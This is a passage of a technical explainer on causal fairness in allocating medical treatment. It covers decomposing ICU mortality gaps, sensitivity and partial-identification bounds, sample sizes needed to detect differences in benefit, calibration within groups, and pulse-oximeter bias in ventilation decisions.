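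*An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity* (Plečko, Secombe and colleagues, 2025) may contain a real case. It compares deaths in hospital among intensive care patients from minority and majority groups in two countries. The Australian data covered 1,035,890 patients in 181 hospitals, of whom 38,736 were Indigenous. The American data came from the Boston hospital in the ventilation study and covered 34,204 White and 4,640 African-American patients. The confounders were age and sex, plus neighbourhood wealth in Australia. The mediators were chronic health, diagnosis and severity of illness.

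The table gives the majority's death rate minus the minority's, in percentage points:

| | Australia | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Indirect | −2.7 | −1.3 |
| Spurious | +1.8 | +1.1 |
| Total | −0.4 | +0.8 |

Minority patients were younger, by an average of 13.6 years in Australia and 6.3 in Boston, which lowered their death rate. Their worse chronic health and more frequent emergency admissions raised it. Surprisingly, the direct effect also lowered their death rate, meaning that among patients with comparable records, those from the minority were less likely to die.

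Plečko and colleagues doubt that biology explains the survival advantage, because it appeared mainly among patients admitted for medical conditions rather than surgery, and in two populations with very different ancestry. They also doubt that unrecorded poverty explains it, since poverty is more common in the minority groups and should make their survival worse.

They suggest instead that minority patients have less access to primary care, so conditions that a family doctor could have treated end up in intensive care. Suppose 600 people in each group have an infection, which is dangerous in 200 of them and milder in 400. Good primary care keeps 300 of the milder cases out of intensive care in the majority, but only 100 in the minority. If 30% of the dangerous cases and 5% of the milder ones die in intensive care, the results are:

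| | Patients in intensive care | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 300 | 65 | 21.7% |
| Minority | 500 | 75 | 15.0% |

More people in the minority group die, yet its patients appear to do better. Adjusting for recorded severity would correct this false impression only if that measure fully distinguished dangerous cases from milder ones.

The Australian database covers nearly all of the country's intensive care units, so Plečko and colleagues could compare admissions with the population. Indigenous people were 2.8 times as likely as others to enter intensive care for a medical reason and 1.8 times as likely after emergency surgery, but 14% less likely after planned surgery. Across 12 combinations of age group and type of admission, the survival advantage tended to be larger where the excess of admissions was larger (a correlation of 0.45). Indigenous patients who survived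 were also more likely to return to intensive care.

This pattern fits the explanation but does not establish it. A correlation across 12 groups is modest evidence, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not account for how common each disease is in each population. Higher rates of disease would bring more Indigenous people into intensive care even if their access to primary care were the same. The researchers could not repeat the comparison for Boston, where they had data from only one hospital.

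The study measured deaths, so it does not show whether these patients gained more or less from any treatment. But the same process could easily distort benefit. If minority patients gained less from ventilators because more of them had milder illness, scoring them as members of the majority would send ventilators to people who did not need them, and would not improve access to family doctors. Plečko and colleagues warn that the direction of an effect alone does not show whether a group suffers discrimination.

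### Setting a limit on the hidden influence

Plecko and Bareinboim leave decisions under imperfect causal knowledge for future work. A hospital that cannot rule out a hidden common cause may still be able to argue that the cause's influence is small. It can then use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how far the results could be wrong.

The robustness example shows how this works. The error in a severely ill woman's adjusted benefit is

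error = (share robust among severely ill women − share robust among severely ill men) × (benefit if robust − benefit if not)

which is (0.80 − 0.67) × 0.20 = 0.027. A hospital that knew neither factor could set limits on both. If it believed that the shares differed by at most 20 percentage points, and that the hidden trait changed the benefit by at most 0.20, her adjusted benefit could be wrong by at most 0.04. Her estimate of 0.233 would become an interval from 0.193 to 0.273, which contains the correct value of 0.260. The limits have to come from medical knowledge or from a smaller study that measured the trait, because they do not follow from the hospital's records.

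Kilbertus and colleagues brought this approach to causal fairness in 2019, examining how sensitive counterfactual fairness is to hidden common causes. In 2024, Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel developed a neural-network version in *Causal fairness under unobserved confounding*.

In *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) ask what share of the people who would die without a treatment receive it, and whether this share differs between groups. They combine a limit on the influence of hidden common causes with data collected before the treatment existed. Nobody was treated then, so these data show how the risk of dying untreated depends on recorded characteristics. The method assumes that this relationship has not changed since, and that the people in each group who would die untreated still have the same mix of characteristics.

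Sometimes the data can narrow the range of possible treatment rates among patients in need without assuming any limit on hidden influence. Suppose the older records show that 90 out of 100 patients would die untreated, and doctors treat 50. At most 10 of those treatments went to patients who would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 went to the 90 who needed them. The treatment rate among those in need is therefore between 44% and 56%. If only 10 patients would die untreated, the 50 treatments might have reached all of them or none, so the rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

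The second situation resembles one that Byun and colleagues faced when they used American health records to study Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19. Few of the eligible outpatients would have died without the drug, so the intervals for each racial group were uninformative. They then assumed a limit, r, on the hidden influence. Among patients with the same record, those who would die untreated could be between 1/r and r times as likely to get the drug as the others.

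When deaths are rare and doctors treat a share t of patients with a given record, the treatment rate among those in need lies roughly between t/r and t × r. If t is 20% and r is 1.11, the interval runs from 18% to 22%. The intervals for two groups overlap unless one group's t is more than r² times the other's, or 1.23 times when r is 1.11.

Black patients' interval stayed below White patients' up to r = 1.11 and below Asian patients' up to r = 1.21. For comparison, the researchers calculated how much diabetes, which they had recorded, changed a patient's chance of getting the drug, and the corresponding ratio was 1.09. They conclude that a hidden factor would need more influence than diabetes to explain the racial gaps.

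That guarantee is fairly weak for the gap between Black and White patients, since 1.11 is barely above 1.09. Doctors have to start Paxlovid within a few days of the first symptoms, so how early a patient sought help could affect the chance of treatment much more than diabetes does. It may also be related to the risk of death.

### Using older records to bound benefit

The treatment rate among people in need is different from the benefit of treatment, but a hospital could use older records to narrow the range for benefit as well. Suppose that 40% of patients with a certain record survived before an operation existed. Surgeons now operate on 80% of such patients, and 75% of those survive. If the hospital operated on everyone, the survival rate would be

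0.80 × 0.75 + 0.20 × (survival rate with surgery among those now left out)

The unknown rate lies between 0 and 1, so survival with surgery is between 60% and 80%. Subtracting the 40% survival rate without it gives a benefit between 0.20 and 0.40. This interval's width, 0.20, equals the share of patients who don't have the operation. Without the older records, the hospital would also be missing the untreated survival rate for the 80% who do have it, and the interval would always have a width of 1. The calculation allows surgeons to choose patients in any way, but it assumes that nothing else has changed, including the rest of the patients' care.

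The interval accounts only for hidden common causes of treatment and outcome. Neither older records nor a randomised trial would change the false direct effect in the robustness example.

### Considering every model that fits the data

An analyst who does not want to assume a limit on the hidden influence can use partial identification, which determines which answers are compatible with the data and the causal diagram. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) applies this method to direct, indirect and spurious effects, allowing hidden common causes wherever the diagram permits them.

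If every recorded variable has a limited number of values, a hidden cause with a limited number of values can reproduce any pattern in the data along with any possible size of the effect, so there is no need to search every form a hidden cause could take. With four yes-or-no variables, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough. An algorithm can therefore draw thousands of models that fit the data, calculate the effect in each, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of those effects.

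The researchers applied this to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The outcome was whether a defendant received a score above 5 out of 10. Some of the intervals, in percentage points, were:

| Effect on the chance of a high score | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Race, spurious (African-American compared with others) | 23.5 to 27.7 | 4 |
| Age, direct (over 30 compared with under 30) | −23.5 to 0.1 | 24 |
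| Sex, indirect (men compared with women) | −5.8 to 17.4 | 23 |
| Sex, spurious (men compared with women) | −12.8 to 15.2 | 28 |

The interval for race is narrow because the diagram has no causal path from race to the score. The spurious effect must therefore equal the whole 25.4-point gap, which can be calculated without a causal model. Rho and colleagues built the diagram with an algorithm that infers causal structure from data, then refined it using background knowledge. *Causal Fairness Analysis*, discussed earlier, made prior offences a mediator between race and the score, so under its diagram part of the gap could be indirect.

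The result for age is less certain than it appears in the table. The interval of −23.5 to 0.1 points, which is mostly negative, is for an average over younger defendants. When the researchers averaged over all defendants, the interval for the direct effect was −0.4 to 9.8 points, which is mostly positive.

These intervals are not guaranteed limits either. The algorithm has to start from an assumption about which hidden causes are more likely, and the 5% of models it discards also fit the data. Rho and colleagues note that an analyst who wants the worst case can use the smallest and largest values instead.

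The data may not determine a single value for an effect, even when there are no hidden common causes. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) estimate the share of people a treatment harms directly and the share it harms through a mediator. They assume there are no hidden common causes but still obtain intervals, because nobody can observe the same person under two treatments. The paths they study start from the treatment, not from a protected attribute.

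Their main example is a randomised experiment that offered American families vouchers to move to less poor neighbourhoods. The outcome was adults' psychological distress, and the mediator was the poverty of their neighbourhoods. The researchers estimated that the offer directly harmed between 32% and 46% of participants, and that it harmed between 4% and 94% through neighbourhood poverty. They count even a slight worsening as harm, so the first interval does not mean that the vouchers seriously hurt a third of the adults.

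The experiment randomised who received an offer, but not where people then lived. Someone with depression might have found it harder to move and also been more distressed years later, which would make depression a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Yan and colleagues adjust for recorded background characteristics and assume that there are no other common causes. If they allowed for others, the interval for direct harm could widen considerably. The interval for indirect harm already spans 90 points, so it could hardly become less informative.

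### When the causal diagram is uncertain

An analyst may also be unsure which way some of the arrows point. Suppose the protected attribute is disability, and an operation has a benefit of 0.20 for high-income patients and 0.10 for low-income patients, who can't afford good aftercare. Among disabled patients, 60% have low incomes, compared with 20% of non-disabled patients. The average benefit is then 0.14 for disabled patients and 0.18 for non-disabled patients.

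If disability reduces people's incomes, income is a mediator and the whole gap of 0.04 is an indirect effect. If low income leads to disability, income is a confounder and the whole gap is spurious. A hospital that objected to indirect effects would raise disabled patients' average benefit to 0.18 in the first case and leave it at 0.14 in the second. Without knowing which is right, it could say only that the correct figure lies within this interval of 0.04. (If both are partly true, the standard fairness model does not fit, because its arrows cannot run in a circle.)

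This uncertainty does not affect the adjustment for a direct effect. Income stays as recorded in either case, so the hospital gets the same score. The hospital does need to be sure that the treatment did not affect income.

*Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (Chikahara, 2026) presents a method for training fair prediction models when only part of the diagram is known. An analyst can learn some of the arrows by testing which variables are statistically independent, but several diagrams usually fit the same test results. With many variables, the analyst has to run many tests, and errors accumulate. Chikahara therefore sorts the variables into groups and looks for arrows between the groups, which takes far fewer tests.

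The method then lists the sets of variables that an analyst might need to adjust for, including at least one that is correct for the true diagram. For each set, it estimates how much the predictions would change if people's sensitive attributes were different but certain permitted characteristics, such as fitness scores for a physically demanding job, stayed the same. During training, it penalises the model for the largest of these estimates.

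Chikahara's method produces a prediction model designed for the worst case, with no interval for the size of an effect. It also assumes no hidden common causes, so it would not help with robustness. Rho and colleagues' algorithm can allow for both problems, because it can draw models from several candidate diagrams and combine the results. They expect the intervals to widen with more diagrams, and they used only one diagram for each attribute in the COMPAS study.

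### When an uncertain benefit still settles the order

A hospital does not need exact benefits to rank patients. Suppose each estimate could be wrong by as much as γ in either direction, and one patient's estimate is a while another's is b, which is lower. In the worst case, the first patient's benefit is really a − γ and the second's is b + γ. The first patient is certain to gain more only if

a − b > 2γ

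With γ = 0.04, the hospital can be sure which of two patients ranks higher when their values are 0.31 and 0.20, but not when they are 0.26 and 0.20.

It also needs to know who belongs above the cut-off. If every estimate could be wrong by γ, the correct cut-off could differ from the estimated one by γ as well. The hospital can therefore be certain only about patients whose estimates are more than 2γ above or below the estimated cut-off. In the cancer model, benefits run evenly from 0 to 1/3 and the cut-off is 1/6:

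| Possible error, γ | Estimates too close to the cut-off | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.147 to 0.187 | 12% |
| 0.04 | 0.087 to 0.247 | 48% |
| 0.12 | All | 100% |

The last row corresponds to a 24-point interval, like the one for the direct effect of age on COMPAS scores. If benefit estimates were that uncertain, the hospital could not be sure whether any patient belonged above or below the cut-off.

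The worst case assumes that the errors for different patients are unrelated, which is often too pessimistic. Suppose the hospital has estimated benefit from a randomised trial and scores everyone as a man. Hidden common causes can then distort the women's adjusted scores but not the men's, because a man's score is his own benefit. A man's and a woman's scores therefore need to differ by only γ for their order to be certain. Two women with the same record have the same error, so the error cannot put one ahead of the other.

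For patients whose order remains uncertain, the hospital could use unadjusted benefit, which requires only that treatment and outcome have no hidden common cause. The severely ill woman in the robustness example had an unadjusted benefit of 0.260, and the interval for her adjusted benefit was 0.193 to 0.273. Since the interval includes 0.260, the hospital cannot tell whether there is any direct effect to remove, and has little justification for moving her down the list.

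## Errors in the estimated benefit

A hospital that has ruled out hidden common causes can still misjudge how much a patient would benefit from treatment. Its records cover a limited number of people, its model is a simplification, and its outcome measure may be inaccurate. These errors matter more when the hospital adjusts for a protected attribute, because the adjustment depends on how benefit differs between groups, which is harder to estimate than the benefit itself.

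### Why a difference between groups takes more patients

Suppose a trial has n patients, half men and half women, and randomly assigns half of each sex to treatment. Outcomes have the same variance, σ², in each of the four resulting groups. The average outcome of k patients then has a variance of σ²/k, and the variance of a difference between two independent averages is the sum of their variances:

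average benefit: σ²/(n/2) + σ²/(n/2) = 4σ²/n

benefit for women: σ²/(n/4) + σ²/(n/4) = 8σ²/n

benefit for men: 8σ²/n

difference between women's and men's benefit: 8σ²/n + 8σ²/n = 16σ²/n

The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is the square root of the variance. It is 2σ/√n for the average benefit and twice that, 4σ/√n, for the difference. Because the standard error is proportional to 1/√n, the trial would need four times as many patients to estimate the difference as precisely as it now estimates the average.

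If about half of the patients survive, a trial needs about 3,100 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an average benefit of 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point difference between men's and women's benefit takes four times as many, about 12,500, if the trial has equal numbers of men and women. Detecting a 2.5-point difference takes about 50,000. If only a fifth of the patients are women, as in the early trials of resynchronisation devices, detecting a difference takes 6.25 times as many patients as detecting an average benefit of the same size.

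These figures are for a single difference averaged over all patients, but counterfactual benefit fairness concerns the difference at every combination of recorded characteristics. If the hospital divides its patients by severity into ten equal-sized groups and estimates the difference in each, every estimate has about three times the standard error of the overall average.

Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric Assessment of the Calibration of Individualized Treatment Effects*, give an example of how badly this can go. They used a large trial of two clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks, and fitted the same formula first to 13,342 patients and then to a random tenth of them. The formula lets the effect of the newer drug, compared with the older one, vary with sex and age. For 60-year-olds, the published coefficients imply these changes in the odds of death:

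| Patients used to fit the model | Deaths among them | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13,342 | About 990 | −20% | −23% |
| About 1,330 | About 90 | +31% | −71% |

In the full data, the newer drug works about equally well for both sexes. A hospital with the smaller data set would estimate a very large direct effect of sex. If it removed this effect by scoring everyone as a man, it would conclude that the newer drug harms 60-year-old women.

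### How the choice of model changes the difference

Analysts often reduce such chance errors by preferring simpler models, but these can miss real differences in benefit. The most common approach, used in the ventilation study's boosted-tree model, is to fit one model that predicts the outcome, with treatment as one of its inputs. The fitting procedure keeps whatever improves its predictions of the outcome, and accounting for a difference in benefit between men and women improves them very little. If half of the patients survive and treatment raises survival by 5 percentage points more in men than in women, accounting for that difference reduces the squared prediction error by about 0.06%. A procedure that penalises complexity may therefore shrink the difference towards zero or ignore it.

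Part of the lost difference can reappear in the coefficients of other variables. Suppose surgery helps men 0.05 more than women, and severity makes no difference to benefit. As in an earlier example, half of all patients are severely ill, and men make up 75% of them and 25% of the rest. The analyst uses ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, with a penalty that would halve the coefficient of a variable on its own. The model estimates that men gain 0.023 more than women, and that severely ill patients gain 0.007 more than others. If the procedure drops the sex difference completely and leaves severity unpenalised, the estimated difference for severely ill patients rises to 0.025, as it was when the hospital left sex out.

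The hospital would therefore report a direct effect less than half its true size, and might decide that there was nothing to remove. If it did score everyone as a man, the shrinkage would not affect the ranking, because it lowers everyone's score by the same amount, but the extra 0.007 for severity would still favour the group with more men.

Fitting separate models to treated and untreated patients avoids this shrinkage, because sex can have a different effect in each model. But it can also produce false differences in benefit. Suppose men's outcomes are 0.05 better than women's with or without treatment, so both benefit equally. The hospital has many untreated patients and few treated ones. The model for untreated patients correctly estimates the difference between men and women as 0.05, while the model for treated patients, fitted to less data with a stronger penalty, estimates it as only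 0.02. When the hospital subtracts the untreated prediction from the treated one, men appear to benefit 0.03 less than women.

Doubly robust methods estimate the benefit more directly. They start with predictions of each patient's outcome with treatment (m₁) and without it (m₀), then use the patient's actual outcome, Y, to correct them. If e is the probability that a patient with this record receives treatment, the corrected value is

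for a treated patient: m₁ − m₀ + (Y − m₁)/e

for an untreated patient: m₁ − m₀ − (Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

The analyst then fits a model of these values to the patients' characteristics. Suppose the first models predict that a group of patients has a 70% survival rate with surgery and 50% without it, and a quarter of the group has surgery. A treated patient who survives is assigned a value of 0.20 + 0.30/0.25 = 1.40, and one who dies is assigned 0.20 − 0.70/0.25 = −2.60. If the predictions are right, the values average 0.20. If the true survival rate with surgery is only 60%, more patients are assigned −2.60 and the average falls to the correct benefit, 0.10.

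Kim and Zubizarreta build their constrained estimates from values like these, and split the data so that no patient's value depends on a model fitted to that patient's data. The individual values are noisy, ranging here from −2.60 to 1.40 when the benefit is 0.20, so the analyst still needs a large sample. A penalty in the final step can still shrink a real difference.

### Scoring a woman as a man takes men like her

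To estimate a woman's treatment benefit as if she were a man, a hospital needs past records of both treated and untreated men with the same background and mediator values as hers. Statisticians call this condition positivity or overlap.

Such men can be rare even in a large data set. In the cancer model, the share of men among patients with a given severity equals that severity, so at a severity of 0.05 only 5% of patients are men. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 past patients at this severity, and surgeons operated on 10% of them regardless of sex. The woman's adjusted benefit is then estimated from 5 men who had surgery and 45 who did not. Its standard error is about 24 percentage points, although the true benefit is less than 2. Scoring everyone as a woman would reduce the standard error at this severity to about 5 points, but the same problem would then appear among the most severe cases,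 where few patients are women.

The software will produce an estimate even when the data include too few comparable men. A regression extrapolates from the line it fitted to more severely ill men, and boosted trees tend to reuse the estimate for the nearest men in the data. Before using the scores, the hospital should therefore count the treated and untreated members of the reference group for each kind of patient. If there are too few, it can leave those patients' benefits unadjusted or collect more data. It could also switch to the other reference value, though this may conflict with the hospital's reason for removing the effect.

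Estimates can also go wrong when some kinds of patient are merely under-represented among the treated. Prosepe, van Geloven and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, studied this problem for liver transplants, which go mostly to the sickest patients. They simulated 200 waiting lists of 2,500 people each, in which the relationship between severity and survival after treatment was curved, then fitted a straight line to it. An ordinary fit followed the curve at the severities most common among treated patients and gave poor estimates at other severities.

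At regular calendar dates, the method compares patients who receive a liver that day with eligible patients who do not. It stops following an untreated patient who later gets a transplant, and gives more weight to similar patients who are still being followed. Among transplanted patients, it gives more weight to those of a type that rarely receives a liver. The weighted estimates of benefit were closer to the truth than those from two simpler methods, but some error remained because the fitted line was still the wrong shape.

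### Errors near the cut-off

Many errors have no effect on who gets treated. If the cut-off is 0.17, a patient is treated whether the hospital estimates their benefit at 0.28 or 0.32. An error matters only if it moves a patient's estimate across the cut-off, and the loss is then the difference between that patient's true benefit and the cut-off.

When chance errors double, about twice as many patients end up on the wrong side, and each of these mistakes costs about twice as much on average. The total loss therefore rises fourfold. In the cancer model, where the cut-off is 1/6, independent errors in each patient's estimate would have these effects:

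| Typical error in estimated benefit | Patients on the wrong side | Fewer survivors per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 0.6 |
| 0.04 | 10% | 2.4 |

The small losses fit Casacuberta and Hardt's finding that coarse estimates are often good enough for the total gain, but they may not be good enough for fairness. Suppose the model is exactly right for men but underestimates every woman's benefit by 0.02. The share of women who get surgery falls from 25% to 22%, so about one in nine of the women who should have had surgery no longer get it. The men who replace them gain almost as much, so there are only one or two extra deaths per 10,000 patients, and a hospital that checked only the average outcome would not notice the error.

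*Measuring the performance of prediction models to personalize treatment choice* proposes decision accuracy, a measure suited to this problem. It assesses how well a model identifies patients whose benefit exceeds a given threshold. A hospital could calculate it at its own threshold, separately for men and women.

### Good predictions of outcome, poor predictions of benefit

A model can predict survival accurately and still be useless for choosing whom to treat. Suppose researchers randomise surgery in the cancer model and fit a formula in which surgery adds the same amount to everyone's survival rate. Standard measures of predictive accuracy would barely distinguish this formula from the correct one, since its squared error in predicting survival is only about 1% larger. But it assigns every patient a benefit of 1/6, so the team can't use it to rank them.

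The same applies to scores that predict who is likely to die. *Optimal regimes with limited resources* (2024) examined prompt admission to intensive care. With realistic numbers of beds, admitting patients by predicted risk gave lower estimated survival than the rule designed to maximise it. With 20 patients and 5 beds, the best rule gave an expected 14.1 survivors. Promptly admitting all 20 would have given 13.3, so prompt admission appeared to harm some patients. A risk score cannot identify those patients.

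Prosepe and colleagues found a similar mismatch in European records of 9,868 patients with cirrhosis. Some patients with MELD urgency scores between 20 and 30 had a larger estimated benefit from a transplant than others with scores between 30 and 40. They calculated that offering each liver to the patient with the highest estimated benefit, rather than the one with the highest MELD score, would add an average of 0.46 life-years over the next three years.

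That figure is probably too high, because it relies on the same estimates that select the patients. The patient at the top of a list is often one whose benefit the model has overestimated. If 20 patients all had a true benefit of 0.20 and the estimates had a typical error of 0.05, the highest estimate would average 0.29. The researchers recommend simulating the whole allocation system to get a more precise figure.

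### When the instrument reads differently by skin colour

Even a perfect model will estimate benefits wrongly if the outcome is measured wrongly. A pulse oximeter estimates oxygen saturation by shining light through the skin, and it tends to overstate saturation in people with dark skin. A blood sample from an artery is more accurate. A patient can therefore have hidden hypoxaemia, meaning dangerously low oxygen despite a reassuring oximeter reading.

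Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, investigated whether this changes who goes on a ventilator. They used MIMIC-IV, the source of the Boston ventilation data, and eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States. They added a second group of mediators, v, to the standard fairness model. This group contains the oximeter reading, the arterial value and the gap between them. Other post-admission measurements, such as laboratory results and breathing rate, stayed in w. The confounders, z, were age, sex and earlier illness.

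They then compared Black patients' expected treatment with what it would have been if their oxygen measurements had followed the pattern of White patients with the same z and w:

effect through oxygen measurements = E[Y if Black] − Σ E[Y | Black, z, w, v] × P(v | White, z, w) × P(w | Black, z) × P(z)

Their estimator is doubly robust and uses boosted trees for the predictions. It also divides the weights by their average. The weights should average 1, but in a small sample they may not, and correcting this made the estimates much more stable in simulations. In the results below, a positive number means more ventilation for Black patients:

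| | eICU | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 37,222 | 4,897 |
| Effect on the share ventilated | −0.21 points | −0.46 points |
| Effect on the length of the first ventilation | +2.3 hours | +7.4 hours |

The effect on whether patients went on a ventilator was very small, perhaps because doctors consider much more than the oximeter reading. The effect on time spent on a ventilator was larger. In both databases, Black patients spent noticeably longer on one when the oximeter showed 90–95% and overstated the arterial value by 10 to 20 points. Zhang and colleagues found that leaving out the other mediators could exaggerate the effect or reverse its direction.

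These numbers reflect real differences in oxygenation as well as the device's error, because v includes the arterial value. The 95% interval for the 7.4 hours is 6.9 to 7.9, which is surprisingly narrow for 4,897 admissions, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The study also required an arterial sample for every patient. A doctor who trusts a falsely high reading may not order one, so the patients most affected by the error could be missing from the data.

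A small effect on decisions does not make saturation a safe outcome for comparing benefit by race. Consider the squared penalty that Plecko and Bareinboim used for saturation below 97%, and suppose an oximeter reads 3 points too high for Black patients:

| | Without ventilation | With ventilation | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True saturation | 88% | 92% | 56 |
| Oximeter reading | 91% | 95% | 32 |

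The error is the same in both columns, so it would cancel out if the outcome were saturation itself, but it does not after squaring. Black patients would seem to gain 24 less than White patients with the same true saturation, so a hospital that ranked patients by this benefit would give Black patients fewer ventilators.

In this case, removing the direct effect would help as long as the hospital scored everyone as White, which would restore the correct benefit of 56. Scoring everyone as Black would give everyone 32. When the error is in a mediator, removing the direct effect can discard a useful correction, as it did in the earlier example of the faulty severity test. A study that used oximeter readings as both a mediator and the outcome would have both problems. Arterial saturation or survival would be a better outcome for any comparison by race. Plecko and Bareinboim compared men and women,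 so the oximeter error would bias their estimated direct effect only if it differed by sex among patients with matching records.

### Checking benefit within each group

A hospital can check estimated benefits for groups of patients, but not for individuals. For example, it can take trial patients whose estimated benefit is about 0.20 and calculate how much higher the survival rate was among those randomly assigned to treatment than among those assigned to no treatment. The estimates are calibrated if this difference is about 0.20 and estimates at other levels also match the observed differences.

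Estimates can be calibrated across all patients but wrong within each group. If men with an estimate of 0.20 gain 0.25, and an equal number of women with the same estimate gain 0.15, the average is exactly right. A hospital that gave these men and women equal chances of treatment would appear to satisfy benefit fairness, even though their true benefits differ. The hospital therefore needs to check calibration separately for men and women, which takes a lot of data. With 2,000 trial patients, ten levels of estimated benefit and two sexes, each comparison has about 50 treated and 50 untreated patients, and a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

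Analysts often summarise the comparison by fitting a line to the groups' observed and estimated benefits, as *Measuring the Performance of Survival Models to Personalize Treatment Choices* describes. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope of 0 means that the estimates are unrelated to who benefits more. This check can be inconclusive. *Prediction of Treatment Benefit With Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* reports a slope of 0.64 in one external sample, with a 95% interval from −1.12 to 2.40. That interval includes the ideal slope as well as negative slopes, which would mean that groups with higher estimated benefit tended to benefit less.

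Sadatsafavi and colleagues test calibration without grouping patients. They sort patients by estimated benefit and add up the errors along the list, using the difference between trial arms in place of individual gains, which can't be observed. If the estimates are calibrated, the running total fluctuates randomly around zero. For the heart-attack model fitted to the smaller sample, the total rose and then fell, which meant that the model underestimated low benefits and overestimated high ones, a typical result of fitting noise. A hospital could run the test on men and women separately.

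Even that would not verify the estimates for every combination of recorded characteristics. Sadatsafavi and colleagues cite the argument that calibration at that level of detail is unachievable.

A trial can still test much of the adjustment for a direct effect. If the hospital scores every patient as if they were a man, it can check the women's adjusted scores against the outcomes of men in a trial, as long as enough of those men have records like the women's.

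### Testing estimates in another trial

Estimates can look accurate in the data that produced them and fail elsewhere, so the most informative check uses a separate trial. Buell, Spicer and colleagues (2024) did this for oxygen saturation targets in patients on a ventilator, in *Individualized Treatment Effects of Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Critically Ill Adults*. On average, choosing a higher or a lower target seems to make no difference. *Conservative Oxygen Targets in Mechanically Ventilated Patients (OXY-BREATHES)* pooled nine trials with 20,447 patients and found a risk ratio of 1.01 for death within 90 days.

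Buell and colleagues looked for patients who do better with one target than the other. They built their model from 1,682 patients in an American trial, choosing among six algorithms. The winner first removes what the patients' characteristics predict about outcome and treatment, then fits the benefit to what is left. They tested it on 965 patients in an Australian and New Zealand trial, divided into thirds by predicted effect:

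| Prediction | Deaths within 28 days, lower target | Deaths within 28 days, higher target | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower target is better | 32.7% | 38.9% | −6.1 points (−16.5 to 4.3) |
| Little difference | 28.7% | 28.5% | 0.2 points (−9.6 to 10.0) |
| Higher target is better | 32.9% | 19.9% | 13.0 points (3.5 to 22.6) |

The differences follow the predictions, which is good evidence that some of the variation is real. The researchers estimated that giving each patient the target predicted to be better would have lowered mortality by 6.4 percentage points. But the model distinguishes poorly between individual patients. It scored 0.55, with an interval from 0.50 to 0.60, on a measure of how often it correctly orders benefits, where 0.5 is chance. It also performed worse when the researchers built it from the second trial and tested it on the first.

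The study compares oxygen targets, not ventilation with no ventilation, so it can't be used to check the Boston estimates. It does show what a hospital would need to assess fairness as well as accuracy. Women made up 28% of the patients predicted to do better with the lower target and 44% of those predicted to do better with the higher one. The article's main results do not include calibration by sex, so a reader cannot tell whether the predictions were equally accurate for women and men. The targets are also oximeter readings, and the model did not include race as an input. If staff keep a patient with dark skin at a reading of 90%, the patient's true saturation may be well below that.

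Buell and colleagues called for a trial of the predictions themselves. Vanderbilt University Medical Center has since set up such a trial, EXPRESS, which randomly assigns patients to a personalised SpO2 target or usual care. The registry entry reproduced in Syfrah (2026) lists a planned 3,000 patients and gives December 2029 as the expected completion date for the main results. Tundra Space's *Examination of Personalized SpO2 Targets* lists the trial as enrolling by invitation.

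If about 30% of patients die, as in the Australian and New Zealand trial, EXPRESS, with 3,000 patients, has an 80% chance of detecting an overall reduction in mortality of about 5 percentage points. It has the same chance of detecting that personalised targets help one sex more than the other only if the reductions in men and women differ by more than 9 percentage points.
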